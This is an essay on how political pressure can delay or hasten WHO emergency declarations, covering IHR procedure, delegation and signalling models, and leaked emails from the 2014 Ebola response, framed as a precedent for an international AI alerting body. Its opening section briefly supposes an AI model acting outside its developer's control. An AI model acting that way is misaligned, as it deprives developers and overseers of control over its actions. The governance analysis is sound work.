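# Political pressure on WHO emergency declarations, and what it suggests for an international AI alerting body

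## How WHO declares an emergency and where pressure can enter

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the health agency of the United Nations. Governments fund it, set its rules and elect its head, the Director-General. Through the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding treaty rules on reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders, they have also given the Director-General sole power to decide whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is WHO's formal alarm to the world. The host state, where the outbreak is happening, may well prefer that WHO not declare one, because travellers cancel trips and neighbours close borders after a declaration. Can an organisation that governments fund, and whose head they elect, raise an alarm that one of them does not want?

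States gave WHO the formal power to declare an emergency in the 2005 International Health Regulations (IHR), after the SARS epidemic of 2003. How freely WHO uses that power is in dispute. Critics accuse it of delaying for political reasons over Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and the new coronavirus in January 2020. They also accuse it of deference to powerful states, meaning that it treats them more gently than the evidence and the rules call for. Political pressure is a broader term that covers any penalty or reward a state attaches to an alarm that is unrelated to whether the danger is real, including a penalty that WHO's staff only expect.

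Some people who work on AI governance want an AI alerting body, an international organisation with authority to warn governments of a serious AI incident, such as a model acting outside its developer's control. Like WHO, it would have to warn of dangers that start inside one state, where the government and companies hold most of the facts and the government might want to withhold them. Its warnings could offend the United States or China. WHO is the natural precedent because its Director-General can already declare an emergency over the objection of the state where it began, and because it has done this work long enough to leave a record of emails, inquiries and dates that outsiders can check.

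### From a signal to a declaration

WHO (2023) describes the early steps as detecting a signal, verifying it, assessing the risk and then considering whether to call in outside experts. The signal can come from the host state, which must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may amount to a PHEIC. It can also come from the press, a laboratory, a doctor or another government. States that find infected travellers or contaminated goods arriving from abroad should, as far as practicable, report them within 24 hours, so an outbreak can come to light through another country's border checks.

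At this stage, the host state can exert pressure by staying silent. It can decline to notify WHO, or delay the assessment that starts the 24-hour deadline for notification. Informants are also exposed, because WHO must share outside reports with states and may keep the source confidential only where that is "duly justified". This gives little protection to a doctor who reports against the wishes of a health ministry.

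Before WHO acts on an outside report, it must ask the host state to verify it. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026) says each state must maintain a national contact office that WHO can reach at all times, so a state cannot claim it was unreachable. Once asked, the state has 24 hours to reply and share the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, with an on-site team if necessary.

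The state can refuse the offer. The IHR give WHO no right of entry and set no penalty for a late or empty answer. The 2024 amendments created a committee of states to support implementation, but its mandate is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks the changes against the old text, shows that the amendments slightly strengthened the provision on what WHO does after a refusal. If the host state refuses to collaborate, WHO "should" now, rather than "may", share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it, while taking the host state's views into account. "Should" is still weaker than "shall", and the United States rejected the 2024 amendments, so the new wording does not bind it.

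Withholding data and refusing entry are probably the host state's strongest forms of pressure, partly because it rarely has to use them openly. Officials can answer on time but with incomplete figures, or say that visas take a week. WHO depends on the same officials for the next set of figures. It also generally cannot share information that a host state notifies with other governments until one of these conditions holds: the Director-General declares a PHEIC, WHO confirms international spread, there is evidence that control is failing or beyond the state's capacity, or the movement of people and goods calls for immediate international measures. Even then, WHO must consult the host state before passing the information on.

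Suppose the evidence is in and the Director-General thinks the event qualifies. The legal definition, reproduced in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), has three parts:

1. The event is "extraordinary".
2. It is a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease.
3. It potentially requires a coordinated international response.

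On 17 May 2026 the Director-General declared a PHEIC over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies each part of the definition to the outbreak. The event was extraordinary because laboratories had confirmed eight cases in Ituri province from only 13 initial samples, local reports gave 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. Those figures suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. It was a risk to other states because two travellers from Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. It also needed international coordination, initially to find out how far the virus had spread.

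The definition has no numerical threshold. Two honest experts can look at the same case counts and disagree about whether an event is "extraordinary", and a Director-General who has given way to a government can describe the result as a scientific judgement. Article 12 of the IHR, which governs the decision, also requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. The article leaves unclear whether likely disruption to trade is a reason to declare an emergency or a reason for caution, so bringing up trade in a meeting does not by itself show that an official is bending to pressure.

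After forming a preliminary view, the Director-General must consult the host state. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, the group of outside experts who advise on declarations, what to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the question of whether there is a PHEIC goes to the committee. The host state may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. The Director-General then makes the final determination, which the host state cannot veto.

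The 48-hour limit is a strong rule, but it covers only open disagreement. It starts once the Director-General has concluded that an emergency is probably under way and has told the host state so. No deadline applies to reaching that conclusion. A government that wants to delay a declaration by two weeks would therefore do better to give WHO ambiguous data than to object at the consultation, where an objection adds two days plus however long the committee takes to meet.

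The consultation also lets a health minister or president put pressure on the Director-General personally. They can threaten to stop cooperating, send WHO's team home or attack the organisation in public. Other states have interests too. A trading partner may want the matter kept quiet, while a government that has already closed its border may want a declaration to justify the closure. Pressure can therefore be for or against a declaration, and an unwarranted declaration would be just as political as a decision to withhold a warranted one.

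The Emergency Committee is supposed to put some distance between politics and the decision, but how much is debatable. The Director-General picks its members from a roster, sets the agenda and supplies the information, so anyone who has swayed the Director-General can also influence what the committee reads. Each state can choose one expert for the roster, and the committee should include at least one expert nominated by the state where the event is occurring. After each meeting the committee prepares a "brief summary report". Members of a different WHO panel, the Review Committee, have an express right to attach a dissent to their report, but the article on Emergency Committee procedure contains no such right. The published statement often doesn't show who argued for waiting, or why.

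The Director-General does not always wait for the committee. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency after consulting the health ministers of Congo and Uganda, and the committee met two days later and agreed. No Director-General had done this before, according to WHO (2026). The 2024 amendments had barely changed the paragraph of Article 12 that the declaration relied on, so earlier Directors-General could apparently have done the same whenever the host state agreed. If the law did not require them to wait for the committee, the lack of committee advice is a weaker explanation for older delays. The 2026 case does not show what happens when a host state objects, since WHO thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" and neither seems to have stood in the way.

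The Director-General alone makes the final decision, so states know whom to pressure. At this stage they can use general forms of leverage: their contributions to WHO's budget, their votes when the Director-General stands for election, and public blame. These are slow and imprecise, but even states without an outbreak can use them, and large contributors have more leverage than small ones.

Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a pandemic emergency, a level above an ordinary PHEIC, through the same procedure. It applies to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely across states, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies or economies, or is at high risk of doing all of these. The event must also require rapid, coordinated international action across whole governments and societies. A separate treaty, the Pandemic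 Agreement, covers research, pathogen samples and the supply of vaccines and other products. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *To tier or not to tier*, expect the higher level to trigger parts of that treaty once it takes effect.

WHO has no comparable formal alert below the PHEIC. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" for events short of the threshold, but states did not adopt it. Zhang and Guo think they were right. WHO already warns governments through a restricted information site and the public through its outbreak bulletins, and in their view a lower formal alert would bring in neither attention nor money. That is a reasonable argument about resources, but it does not address political pressure. With a single threshold, the diplomatic consequences of an alarm depend on one yes-or-no decision, so a government knows exactly which decision to fight. A lower step might make the first warning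 diplomatically easier to give, but it might also let a nervous Director-General stop there instead of declaring a PHEIC.

### What a declaration compels

A PHEIC declaration requires very little of other governments. After declaring one, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as "non-binding advice". For example, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised Congo and Uganda to trace and monitor contacts for 21 days, screen everyone leaving through airports, ports and land crossings, and report cases to WHO daily. It asked neighbouring states to prepare laboratories and response teams, and advised every other country against suspending flights or denying entry to travellers from the affected states.

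The IHR give governments considerable room to ignore that last piece of advice. A government may impose stricter measures if they have a scientific basis and are no more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. If the measures significantly interfere with international traffic, for instance by turning travellers away or holding them for more than 24 hours, the government must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons. WHO may then ask it to reconsider, but has no further powers in the matter.

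Most of the firm duties that a declaration triggers fall on WHO itself. It must publish the decision with the committee's views and membership, and work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and treatments. States must help remove these barriers when asked, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". The Director-General also gains authority, and Villarreal (2022) treats the PHEIC procedure as the express legal basis for WHO's executive emergency powers, but these are mainly powers to advise, convene and coordinate. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and the host state may propose ending the emergency at any time, so the dispute can resume long after the declaration.

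An outbreak can also grow large after a prompt alarm. By 17 November 2026, six months after the declaration that did not wait for a committee, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The size of an epidemic is therefore a poor guide to whether WHO raised the alarm on time. It is better to look at what its staff knew, when they knew it, and what they did about it.

A declaration compels little, but a host state may still fight one because other governments close borders and airlines drop routes in response. WHO can only advise them not to. In its May 2026 declaration, WHO warned that such restrictions have "no basis in science" and can harm local economies. A Director-General who asks a government to accept a declaration cannot promise to protect it from these consequences, and the government knows this when the consultation begins.

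### Explicit demands and anticipated costs

Sometimes a state makes an explicit demand of WHO. A minister might phone to ask for another week, or an ambassador might mention next year's contribution. Such a demand can leave evidence, such as a letter, a call log, a note for the file, or the memories of the two people involved. An inquiry with access to documents and witnesses knows what to look for, although a careful minister will avoid writing anything down.

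Sometimes WHO officials soften or delay a warning without any government asking them to. An official drafting a risk assessment might remember that WHO lost access to the ministry after the last blunt one, and so tone down a sentence or wait for one more laboratory result. The government may never learn of it. Because the pressure comes from consequences that the secretariat (WHO's permanent staff and their head) expects, no message between the state and WHO will record it. Any surviving record will be internal, perhaps an email in which an official cites a president's likely anger as a reason to hold off, or a recording of a meeting. Without such a record, the only trace is a pattern across many outbreaks, with WHO raising the alarm later on similar evidence when the host state has more to lose or more power to retaliate.

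The accusations about 2014 and January 2020 mix government demands with WHO holding back on its own account. If investigators find no demand, that is some evidence that the government didn't make one, but WHO could still have held back without being asked. Likewise, a rule that forbids governments to lobby the Director-General would not address fear that arises without lobbying.

Pressure that works through anticipated consequences is also harder to tell from good judgement. WHO needs the host state's data and permission to work, so holding off on a declaration for a week to keep a team in the country may save more lives than making one that gets the team expelled. The test is whether the official would have made the same choice if controlling the disease had been the only thing at stake. It is rarely possible to tell from a single case, even with access to the official's emails, because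 the official may not have known either.

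## Theory: why a secretariat might delay an alarm

An official might hold back a draft declaration for a week because they fear the states that fund WHO, because they need the next set of figures from the country with the outbreak, or because they worry that governments will ignore the next alarm if this one proves false. Political scientists and economists have theories about each motive, and each motive would produce a different pattern of delays.

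### Delegation and the threat of punishment

Principal-agent theory treats states as principals and the secretariat as the agent that works for them. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues applied the theory to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). Büthe's review of the book quotes its definition of delegation as a "grant of authority" that the principals can revoke. Hawkins and colleagues found that states control these bodies in much the same ways as domestic principals control their agents. For WHO, that means choosing the Director-General, monitoring the staff and cutting the budget if the staff depart from what states want.

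These controls don't always work. Graham's *International organizations as collective agents* examines WHO's efforts to improve health systems between 1982 and 2008 and finds that WHO's internal divisions made it harder for states to oversee, select and punish its staff. *Regaining control of errant agents?* (2017), which compares WHO in the 1990s with the European Commission in 2015, concludes that states regain control more easily when an organisation is less fragmented and they can credibly threaten to cut its budget. Emergency declarations are unusually easy to control by that standard, since one elected person makes them. States may therefore have more control over WHO's alarms than over its health-system programmes.

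If fear of punishment drives delay, we would expect WHO to defer most to the states with the most power over it, wherever the outbreak is. A large contributor could slow an alarm about an ally's outbreak, while a small, poor state could do little to delay an alarm about its own. But WHO answers to nearly 200 member states, and they disagree. When one government threatens to cut its contribution over an alarm, other large contributors may want the alarm.

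### Silence in exchange for access

Even a poor state can have leverage if the outbreak is on its territory, since WHO may avoid criticising it publicly in order to keep receiving its data and retain access to the country. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) formally models this as an "overriding cost" that WHO incurs whenever it publishes information about an outbreak without the host state's consent. The host state can immediately obstruct WHO's missions, and in the long run states may give WHO less autonomy. WHO needs the host state's goodwill even for routine announcements, because it generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities before it verifies an outbreak, according to *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*.

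Staying silent does not always secure a government's cooperation. In the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO got more access to the outbreak in China after it raised the alarm than before. Fang and Stone, in *International Organizations as Policy Advisors*, recount that WHO asked China's health ministry about an outbreak on 10 February. The ministry replied the next day that there had been about 300 cases and five deaths and that the situation was under control. It then stopped two WHO teams from leaving Beijing. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and on 23 March China let a team travel to Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began.

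That is only one case, and by March WHO also had reports of infected hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi. Once it could learn about the disease elsewhere, it had less to lose by offending Beijing. If the need for access drives delay, WHO should be most cautious when the host state is its only source, and blunter once cases appear abroad. Its public praise of China in January 2020 may have been part of a bargain for access.

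Some examples fit both theories. Worsnop (2017) points out in *Provoking Barriers* that more than 40 states restricted trade or travel against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and more than 40 did so during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. WHO had the authority to name them publicly but did not. Worsnop attributes this to WHO's reliance on states for money and cooperation, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two mattered more.

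### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how a political cost turns into days of delay. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *M* the loss from missing a real emergency, *F* the loss from a false alarm, and *K* the political cost of declaring, which the Director-General pays whether or not the emergency is real. The Director-General does better to declare when the expected loss from silence is greater than the expected loss from declaring:

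*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *K*

Solving for *p* gives a threshold of (*F* + *K*) / (*M* + *F*). The Director-General declares once the probability rises above it.

Suppose *M* is 9 and *F* is 1. With no political cost, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If *K* rises to 3, the threshold becomes 4/10, or 40%. This raises the required odds that the emergency is real from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, a sixfold increase. If new evidence doubles the odds every three days, that increase takes about 2.6 doublings, so the political cost delays the declaration by about eight days.

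A deadlier disease shortens this delay less than one might expect. If *M* is 99 instead of 9, the threshold is 1% without political cost and 4% with it, but the probability of an emergency still takes about six days to rise from 1% to 4%. When missing an emergency would be very harmful, the delay depends mostly on the size of *K* relative to *F*. If *K* is as large as *M*, the threshold reaches 100% and the Director-General never declares.

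When states push for a declaration, *K* is negative. With *K* at −0.5, the threshold falls to 5% and the declaration comes about three days too early. At −1 the threshold is zero, so the slightest suspicion would be enough to trigger a declaration. An inquiry that looks only for late alarms would miss this kind of pressure.

### What listeners learn from an alarm

If governments know that *K* is 3, they can infer from a declaration that the probability is above 40%, but from silence only that it is below 40%. If they wrongly think *K* is zero, they will take silence to mean that the probability is below 10%, and they may not prepare.

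Economists study this problem with signalling models, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver who then acts. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in equilibrium, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reports only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more informative the report can be. A PHEIC decision is a very coarse report of this kind, because WHO can only declare an emergency or not declare one.

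An alarm can be informative even if listeners don't know the sender's bias. Knowing the bias can even make communication harder, because a sender who expects listeners to correct for it has a reason to exaggerate more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) note in *Clearly Biased Experts* that in Sobel and Crawford's model, knowledge of the bias often prevents communication that would otherwise be possible. They then show that a known bias does less harm when the sender reports on at least two things at once. For example, a news network may want viewers to take two scandals seriously, especially the first. Viewers discount what it says about the first, but the network can still credibly tell them something about how the two compare.

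By analogy, governments that think WHO is too cautious might still believe it about which of two outbreaks is worse, or about whether a disease spreads easily but rarely kills. They could then learn things from a detailed risk assessment that they couldn't learn from a yes-or-no declaration. The analogy is loose, because Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume the sender wants the same reaction whatever the truth is, which fits a salesperson better than a health agency.

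A neutral body is not always believed either. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models mediators who tell one side in a dispute that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, so neither side believes it. Advice to concede is credible only from a mediator who is partly on the listener's side. In Kydd's main example, Russia warned Serbia's leader in 1999 that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and he believed it because Russia was sympathetic to Serbia. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* (Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues) adds that mediators from democracies can gain credibility because their press is more likely to expose a lie.

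Kydd's argument implies that if governments think WHO is lenient toward a powerful host state, they should take an alarm about that state more seriously, because WHO would have avoided raising it if it could. But they should learn much less from WHO's silence. Researchers have since run survey experiments on how perceived bias affects the public's trust in WHO.

The host state's government also has to decide whether to believe the alarm. In *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics*, Fang (2008) argued that international institutions can influence democratic leaders through domestic politics, and can even force leaders with private agendas to behave like those without. Fang and Stone wanted an explanation that also covered autocracies. In their model, a government hears a warning from an international body and decides whether to hand the problem to a domestic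 expert. Acting is a burden for the government but not for the body or the expert, so the body wants the expert to take over even when the body sees no crisis. The government knows this and ignores the warning.

The result changes if the expert is probably a zealot who will demand drastic action regardless of the facts. The body would not want to put a zealot in charge unless the crisis were real, so the government can believe its warning. An expert who is probably biased towards doing nothing does not have this effect. Fang and Stone think SARS fits the model. Chinese health experts seemed likely to push for changes that the leadership considered radical, and WHO would have lost standing in China if it had given them more influence over a minor outbreak. But China's leaders could have changed course in April 2003 without trusting WHO, because tourism had fallen sharply after the March alert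 and a Chinese doctor had publicly contradicted the official figures.

Signalling models also suggest that a secretariat might delay because a false alarm would make it less able to persuade governments next time. That loss belongs in *F*, since only a false alarm causes it, but it raises the threshold just as *K* does. If fear of this loss affects WHO's decisions, we should expect WHO to be slower for a while after an alarm that governments judged unnecessary, whichever state is the next host.

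### Why host states conceal outbreaks

The host state must decide whether to report an outbreak, often before WHO knows about it. Reporting risks border closures, which can quickly follow a declaration. In Worsnop's data on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, 44 states imposed excessive trade or travel barriers. Of these, 42 did so after WHO's declaration on 8 August, and almost half of the 44 acted within two weeks of it. Holding the number of cases constant, about 1.3 more states imposed barriers per day in those two weeks than at other times.

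The declaration may not have caused all of this. Two infected American health workers had been flown home on 2 August, and continental Europe confirmed its first case on 7 August. Worsnop argues that severity and fear in rich countries don't explain the timing, since neither case numbers nor deaths predicted when states imposed barriers, and richer states were no more likely to impose them in those two weeks. But a second wave of barriers followed in October, just after the first local transmission in the United States, so other alarming news can have the same effect. Still, a host state's fear of a declaration has some basis.

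Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease* (2019), used data on how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found evidence that unwillingness, as well as weak surveillance, caused delays. A government can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for outbreaks. Laxminarayan and Malani's *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2006) models both the decision to look for outbreaks and the decision to disclose them. A health ministry that does little testing can truthfully tell WHO that it has no confirmed cases.

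*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, notes that reporting an outbreak can bring vaccines and medical help as well as trade restrictions. In Ge's model, the balance depends on a country's ties to the powerful states that send aid and impose bans. Well-connected countries get more aid and fewer bans, so they report willingly. Isolated countries report only if they expect WHO to publish anyway. Making it easier for WHO to override these countries, which is close to lowering *K* in the example above, therefore makes concealment less useful to them.

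Ge tested this with the outbreak bulletins that WHO published about 151 countries between 1996 and 2019. After the 2005 revision of the IHR allowed WHO to publish without the host state's consent, bulletins increased more for countries that were politically distant from the United States, measured by United Nations votes. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference. The direction of the result is fairly robust, but the estimated size more than quadruples when Ge allows for separate trends in each country. Bulletins also reflect WHO's own willingness to publish. Ge partly addresses this by removing bulletins that gave no sign of government cooperation and finds the same pattern, but WHO still chose which of the remaining events to publish.

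### Telling the explanations apart

Anyone who accuses WHO of giving in to pressure also has to rule out the simpler explanation that its staff did not yet know enough. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Reason for delay | Which alarms come late | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment by states | Those that a powerful state opposes, wherever the outbreak is | The state drops its objection, or other powerful states want an alarm |
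| Need for data and access | Those where the host state is the main source of information | Cases abroad, a leak or another independent source |
| Fear of losing credibility | Those that follow an alarm governments judged false | Evidence strong enough to convince sceptics |
| Honest uncertainty | Those where tests are slow or the disease is unfamiliar | The missing evidence |

Cases abroad make WHO less dependent on the host state, but they are also new evidence about the disease. If WHO declares an emergency soon after the first exported case, it may have waited because it needed the host state's cooperation for access or because it was honestly uncertain. To tell which, an inquiry would need to know what staff thought before that case appeared. If they already considered an emergency likely but said something milder in public, uncertainty is a poor explanation for the delay.

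Real uncertainty can also have a political cause. In the example with *K* at zero, if the probability of an emergency starts at 1% and the odds double every three days, the probability reaches the 10% threshold in about ten days. If the host state withholds data and this slows the doubling to every six days, it takes about 21 days. The extra ten days or so are longer than the delay from a political cost of 3, even though nobody has pressured the Director-General. Ge's model cannot capture this because it assumes that WHO can see how severe the outbreak is. So even if an inquiry finds that WHO's staff were honestly unsure, the host state may still have caused the delay.

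A high threshold also doesn't prove that politics was involved. A Director-General who sincerely puts the harm of a false alarm at 6 rather than 1 will wait for 40% even if *K* is zero. One who expects border closures to keep aid workers out will also wait longer, because that harm follows any declaration and so raises the threshold in the same way as *K*. The dates of declarations alone can't distinguish these reasons from political pressure.

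Comparing host states can help show whether political pressure delayed an alarm, since an official's honest view of the harm a false alarm does should not depend on the host state's power. Internal records are better evidence, because staff who are waiting for a test result will usually say so and press the laboratory for it.

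## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: internal emails and official inquiries

On 23 March 2014, WHO announced a "rapidly evolving outbreak" of Ebola in Guinea in two sentences on its website. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, declared a PHEIC 138 days later, on 8 August. For some of that time, WHO staff misjudged the epidemic. But emails and memos leaked the following year show that senior officials also argued against a declaration because of how governments would react. Outsiders rarely get to read such internal discussions from a time when an epidemic was still growing.

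### From the first notice to the declaration

The virus began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, about three months before anyone identified it. On 25 March 2014, WHO staff set out the warning signs in a memo to the organisation's Africa director. Guinea had never had Ebola before, health workers were dying, and reports of infections were arriving from Liberia and Sierra Leone. The same day, the Africa office approved an internal emergency grade, which organises WHO's own staff but does not alert other governments.

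| Date in 2014 | Reported toll | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 111 suspected cases, 79 deaths | WHO's Geneva and Africa offices hold an urgent teleconference |
| Mid-April | At least 100 deaths in Guinea | Africa-office staff ask Geneva for experienced responders |
| 10 June | 440 cases | Senior officials send Chan a memo on the risks of declaring |
| 17 June | 528 cases | Liberia reports its first new deaths since April |
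| Late July | Almost 1,000 cases | An infected traveller flies from Liberia to Nigeria |
| 4 August | 1,711 cases, including 932 deaths | Chan's Emergency Committee is two days from its first meeting |

WHO gave mixed messages in public. Spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters in early April that the outbreak "isn't different from previous outbreaks", and on Twitter he asked whether a critic wanted to disrupt a country's economic life over 130 cases. On 8 April, other WHO officials told a press conference that it was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had ever faced.

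By mid-May the epidemic seemed to be fading. Guinea's health minister told WHO's member states at their annual assembly that control measures were giving encouraging results. Then Sierra Leone reported 16 suspected or confirmed cases, and the two countries recorded about 150 new infections between 28 May and 10 June. In late June Chan received a report calling for more forceful leadership from WHO. She convened a meeting of officials in Ghana in early July but did not declare an emergency. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July.

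On 30 July Joanne Liu, the international president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity treating many of the patients, told Chan in person that she had the authority to declare an emergency and should use it. According to WHO (2014), the Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August and agreed unanimously that the outbreak qualified. Chan accepted its advice the next day. The decision took two days once the experts met, so almost all of the delay came earlier, at the stage where the IHR set no deadline.

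### The April and June messages

The Associated Press (AP) reported in March 2015 on internal WHO documents it had obtained. It posted six of them online, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. CBS News ran the full story as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

In April, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to Geneva that many health workers at the main hospital in Conakry, Guinea's capital, had come into contact with the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders, under the subject line "WE NEED SUPPORT". Another official, Stella Chungong, warned that frightened staff might abandon the hospital and that new cases were appearing unexpectedly. WHO sent Pierre Formenty, a top Ebola specialist. He reported that patients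 all over the city had no known link to earlier cases, so part of the epidemic was "hidden" and could flare up at any time.

These messages show that officials in Geneva knew by April that the case counts were too low. Nobody in them asks for a declaration, so they are not evidence that WHO gave in to pressure from anyone.

On 4 June, Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, wrote to Sylvie Briand, who ran the pandemic and epidemic diseases department in Geneva. He said senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring a global emergency, and asked for her advice. Briand replied the next day that she thought a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries concerned. She called it a "last resort" and preferred to use "other diplomatic means for now".

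On 10 June, Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others warned Chan in a memo that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. They also cautioned that declaring an emergency, or even convening the Emergency Committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

These officials gave several reasons, and only some of them are political. Whether a declaration would help control Ebola is a question about disease control. Even a Director-General who feared no government might weigh the harm to the affected countries, because lost trade and closed borders hurt people. Briand told AP that for developing countries a declaration is "sort of a death warrant you're signing", and she had grounds for worry. The wave of travel and trade barriers that Worsnop counted followed the August declaration.

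The "hostile act" warning, by contrast, concerns how governments would feel about WHO, not whether Ebola was spreading or how much a declaration would harm ordinary Guineans. This is political pressure, but apparently only anticipated, since AP did not report that any government had asked WHO to hold off.

WHO's reluctance to convene the committee is perhaps more revealing than its reluctance to declare an emergency. A meeting commits WHO to nothing, and officials who were unsure about the evidence would have had a reason to call one. The reluctance need not have been wholly diplomatic, since news of a meeting can itself make airlines and border officials nervous. Still, an organisation that won't consult its experts for fear of offending someone isn't delaying because it needs better data.

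AP also reported that officials worried about the hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, which fell in October that year. AP paraphrased this worry instead of quoting a document, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the "hostile act" warning.

### Guinea's figures

Guinea's health ministry gave WHO only confirmed cases and deaths and withheld the suspected and probable ones. That makes a large difference in an Ebola epidemic, because if relatives bury a patient before anyone takes a blood sample, the case is never confirmed. Laboratories had confirmed 1,070 of the 1,711 cases in the regional count of 4 August, so reporting only confirmed cases would have left out 37% of the total.

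Formenty wrote in a trip report that Guinea's practice was intended to "minimize artificially the magnitude" of the outbreak and so reassure foreign workers in the mining industry. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and earns most of its foreign currency from it. The hajj was also a factor, since new Saudi travel restrictions would have been a political liability for the government of an overwhelmingly Muslim country. A government spokesman, Albert Damantang Camara, told AP that officials had never tried to hide the scope of the outbreak.

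WHO sent Briand to Guinea in June to ask for more openness. The dispute became public when the government criticised WHO for publishing figures that conflicted with its own. WHO officials then told Chan that the Guinean authorities saw the discrepancy "as a threat to their credibility". Marc Poncin, MSF's head of mission in Guinea, complained that WHO staff there kept contradicting MSF's warnings, which suited a government that "didn't want to frighten investors".

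Guinea did openly pressure WHO, but over case counts. When a government has attacked officials over a table of them, those officials have good reason to expect worse over an emergency declaration. The withheld cases would also have slowed WHO's recognition of the emergency even if nobody at its headquarters had cared what Guinea thought.

### WHO's denial

Within days of AP's story, on 23 March 2015, WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris told reporters that "political considerations did not play a role" and that AP had misinterpreted the documents, CTV News reported. According to WHO's internal talking points, the organization held off because it first needed to see whether Ebola threatened countries beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In this account, people crossed the borders between those three so freely that spread among them was little evidence of the risk to countries without such constant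 traffic, and that risk became clear only when the sick traveller reached Nigeria in July.

This is hard to reconcile with the legal definition, which requires a risk to other states through international spread and makes no exception for neighbours with porous borders. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, called it "a very strange argument" to say that an epidemic in three countries was not international. The 10 June memo also weakens WHO's position, since it already predicted cases in three more countries. WHO could reply that the three additional countries all border Guinea, but if officials were waiting for a case further away, it is odd that the memo raises the risk of offending governments as an objection.

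The flat denial is less credible. Briand told AP that postponing the alert had made sense because of its possible economic consequences, and in July 2015 a panel that Chan had appointed listed "concerns about challenging governments" among the causes of the delay.

A narrower denial would be easier to defend. The memo is advice to Chan and does not record her reasoning, and she declined AP's requests for an interview. The messages AP quotes about a declaration date from early June, so they can't explain why WHO waited through July, when the count roughly doubled. The documents establish that Chan's senior advisers weighed governments' anger and presented it to her as a risk, but not that she would have declared an emergency in June if they had left it out.

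### What else slowed WHO down

WHO can reasonably defend its conduct in the spring. It had deployed 113 people by 7 May 2014, 88 of them to Guinea, whereas in the previous decade it had typically sent two to five experts to an Ebola outbreak. The largest earlier outbreak, in Uganda in 2000, had infected 425 people, and the West African count did not pass that until June. Responders had contained every previous outbreak with the same methods, which in mid-May seemed to be working again. Officials who thought in early May that the epidemic would soon end were wrong but not unreasonable, though Formenty's report of hidden cases should have made them less confident.

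WHO was also short of money and staff. Member states had cut its 2014 and 2015 budget for outbreaks and crises by 51%, and one department central to emergency work had shrunk from 90 people to 36. In the same months WHO was dealing with polio, which it had declared an emergency in May, and with Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease that had killed 204 people by early June. It was also responding to wars in Syria, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. One of its scientists, Stephane Hugonnet, warned a meeting on 2 June that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks".

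This explains a good deal about why WHO sent too few people, including some who had never managed Ebola, but much less about why it did not declare an emergency sooner. A declaration takes few of WHO's own resources and is meant to bring in outside help, so an overwhelmed agency has more reason to make one. WHO told AP that people confuse the declaration with the operational response. If the two are separate, WHO can't use a shortage of responders to excuse a late declaration.

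WHO has six regional offices, largely independent of Geneva, and the Africa office had a poor reputation. CityNews' *World Health Organization admits it botched handling of Ebola* (2014) describes a draft internal review, leaked in October 2014, in which WHO staff blamed incompetent colleagues, missing information and WHO's own bureaucracy. They wrote that "nearly everyone" had missed "some fairly plain writing on the wall". According to KFF, a health policy organisation, WHO replied that this was a first draft that nobody had fact-checked. Oyewale Tomori, a Nigerian virologist and former WHO staff member who sat on the Emergency Committee, told AP that WHO had competent people in Africa but that they never reached positions where they could act. One reason, he said, was that WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities.

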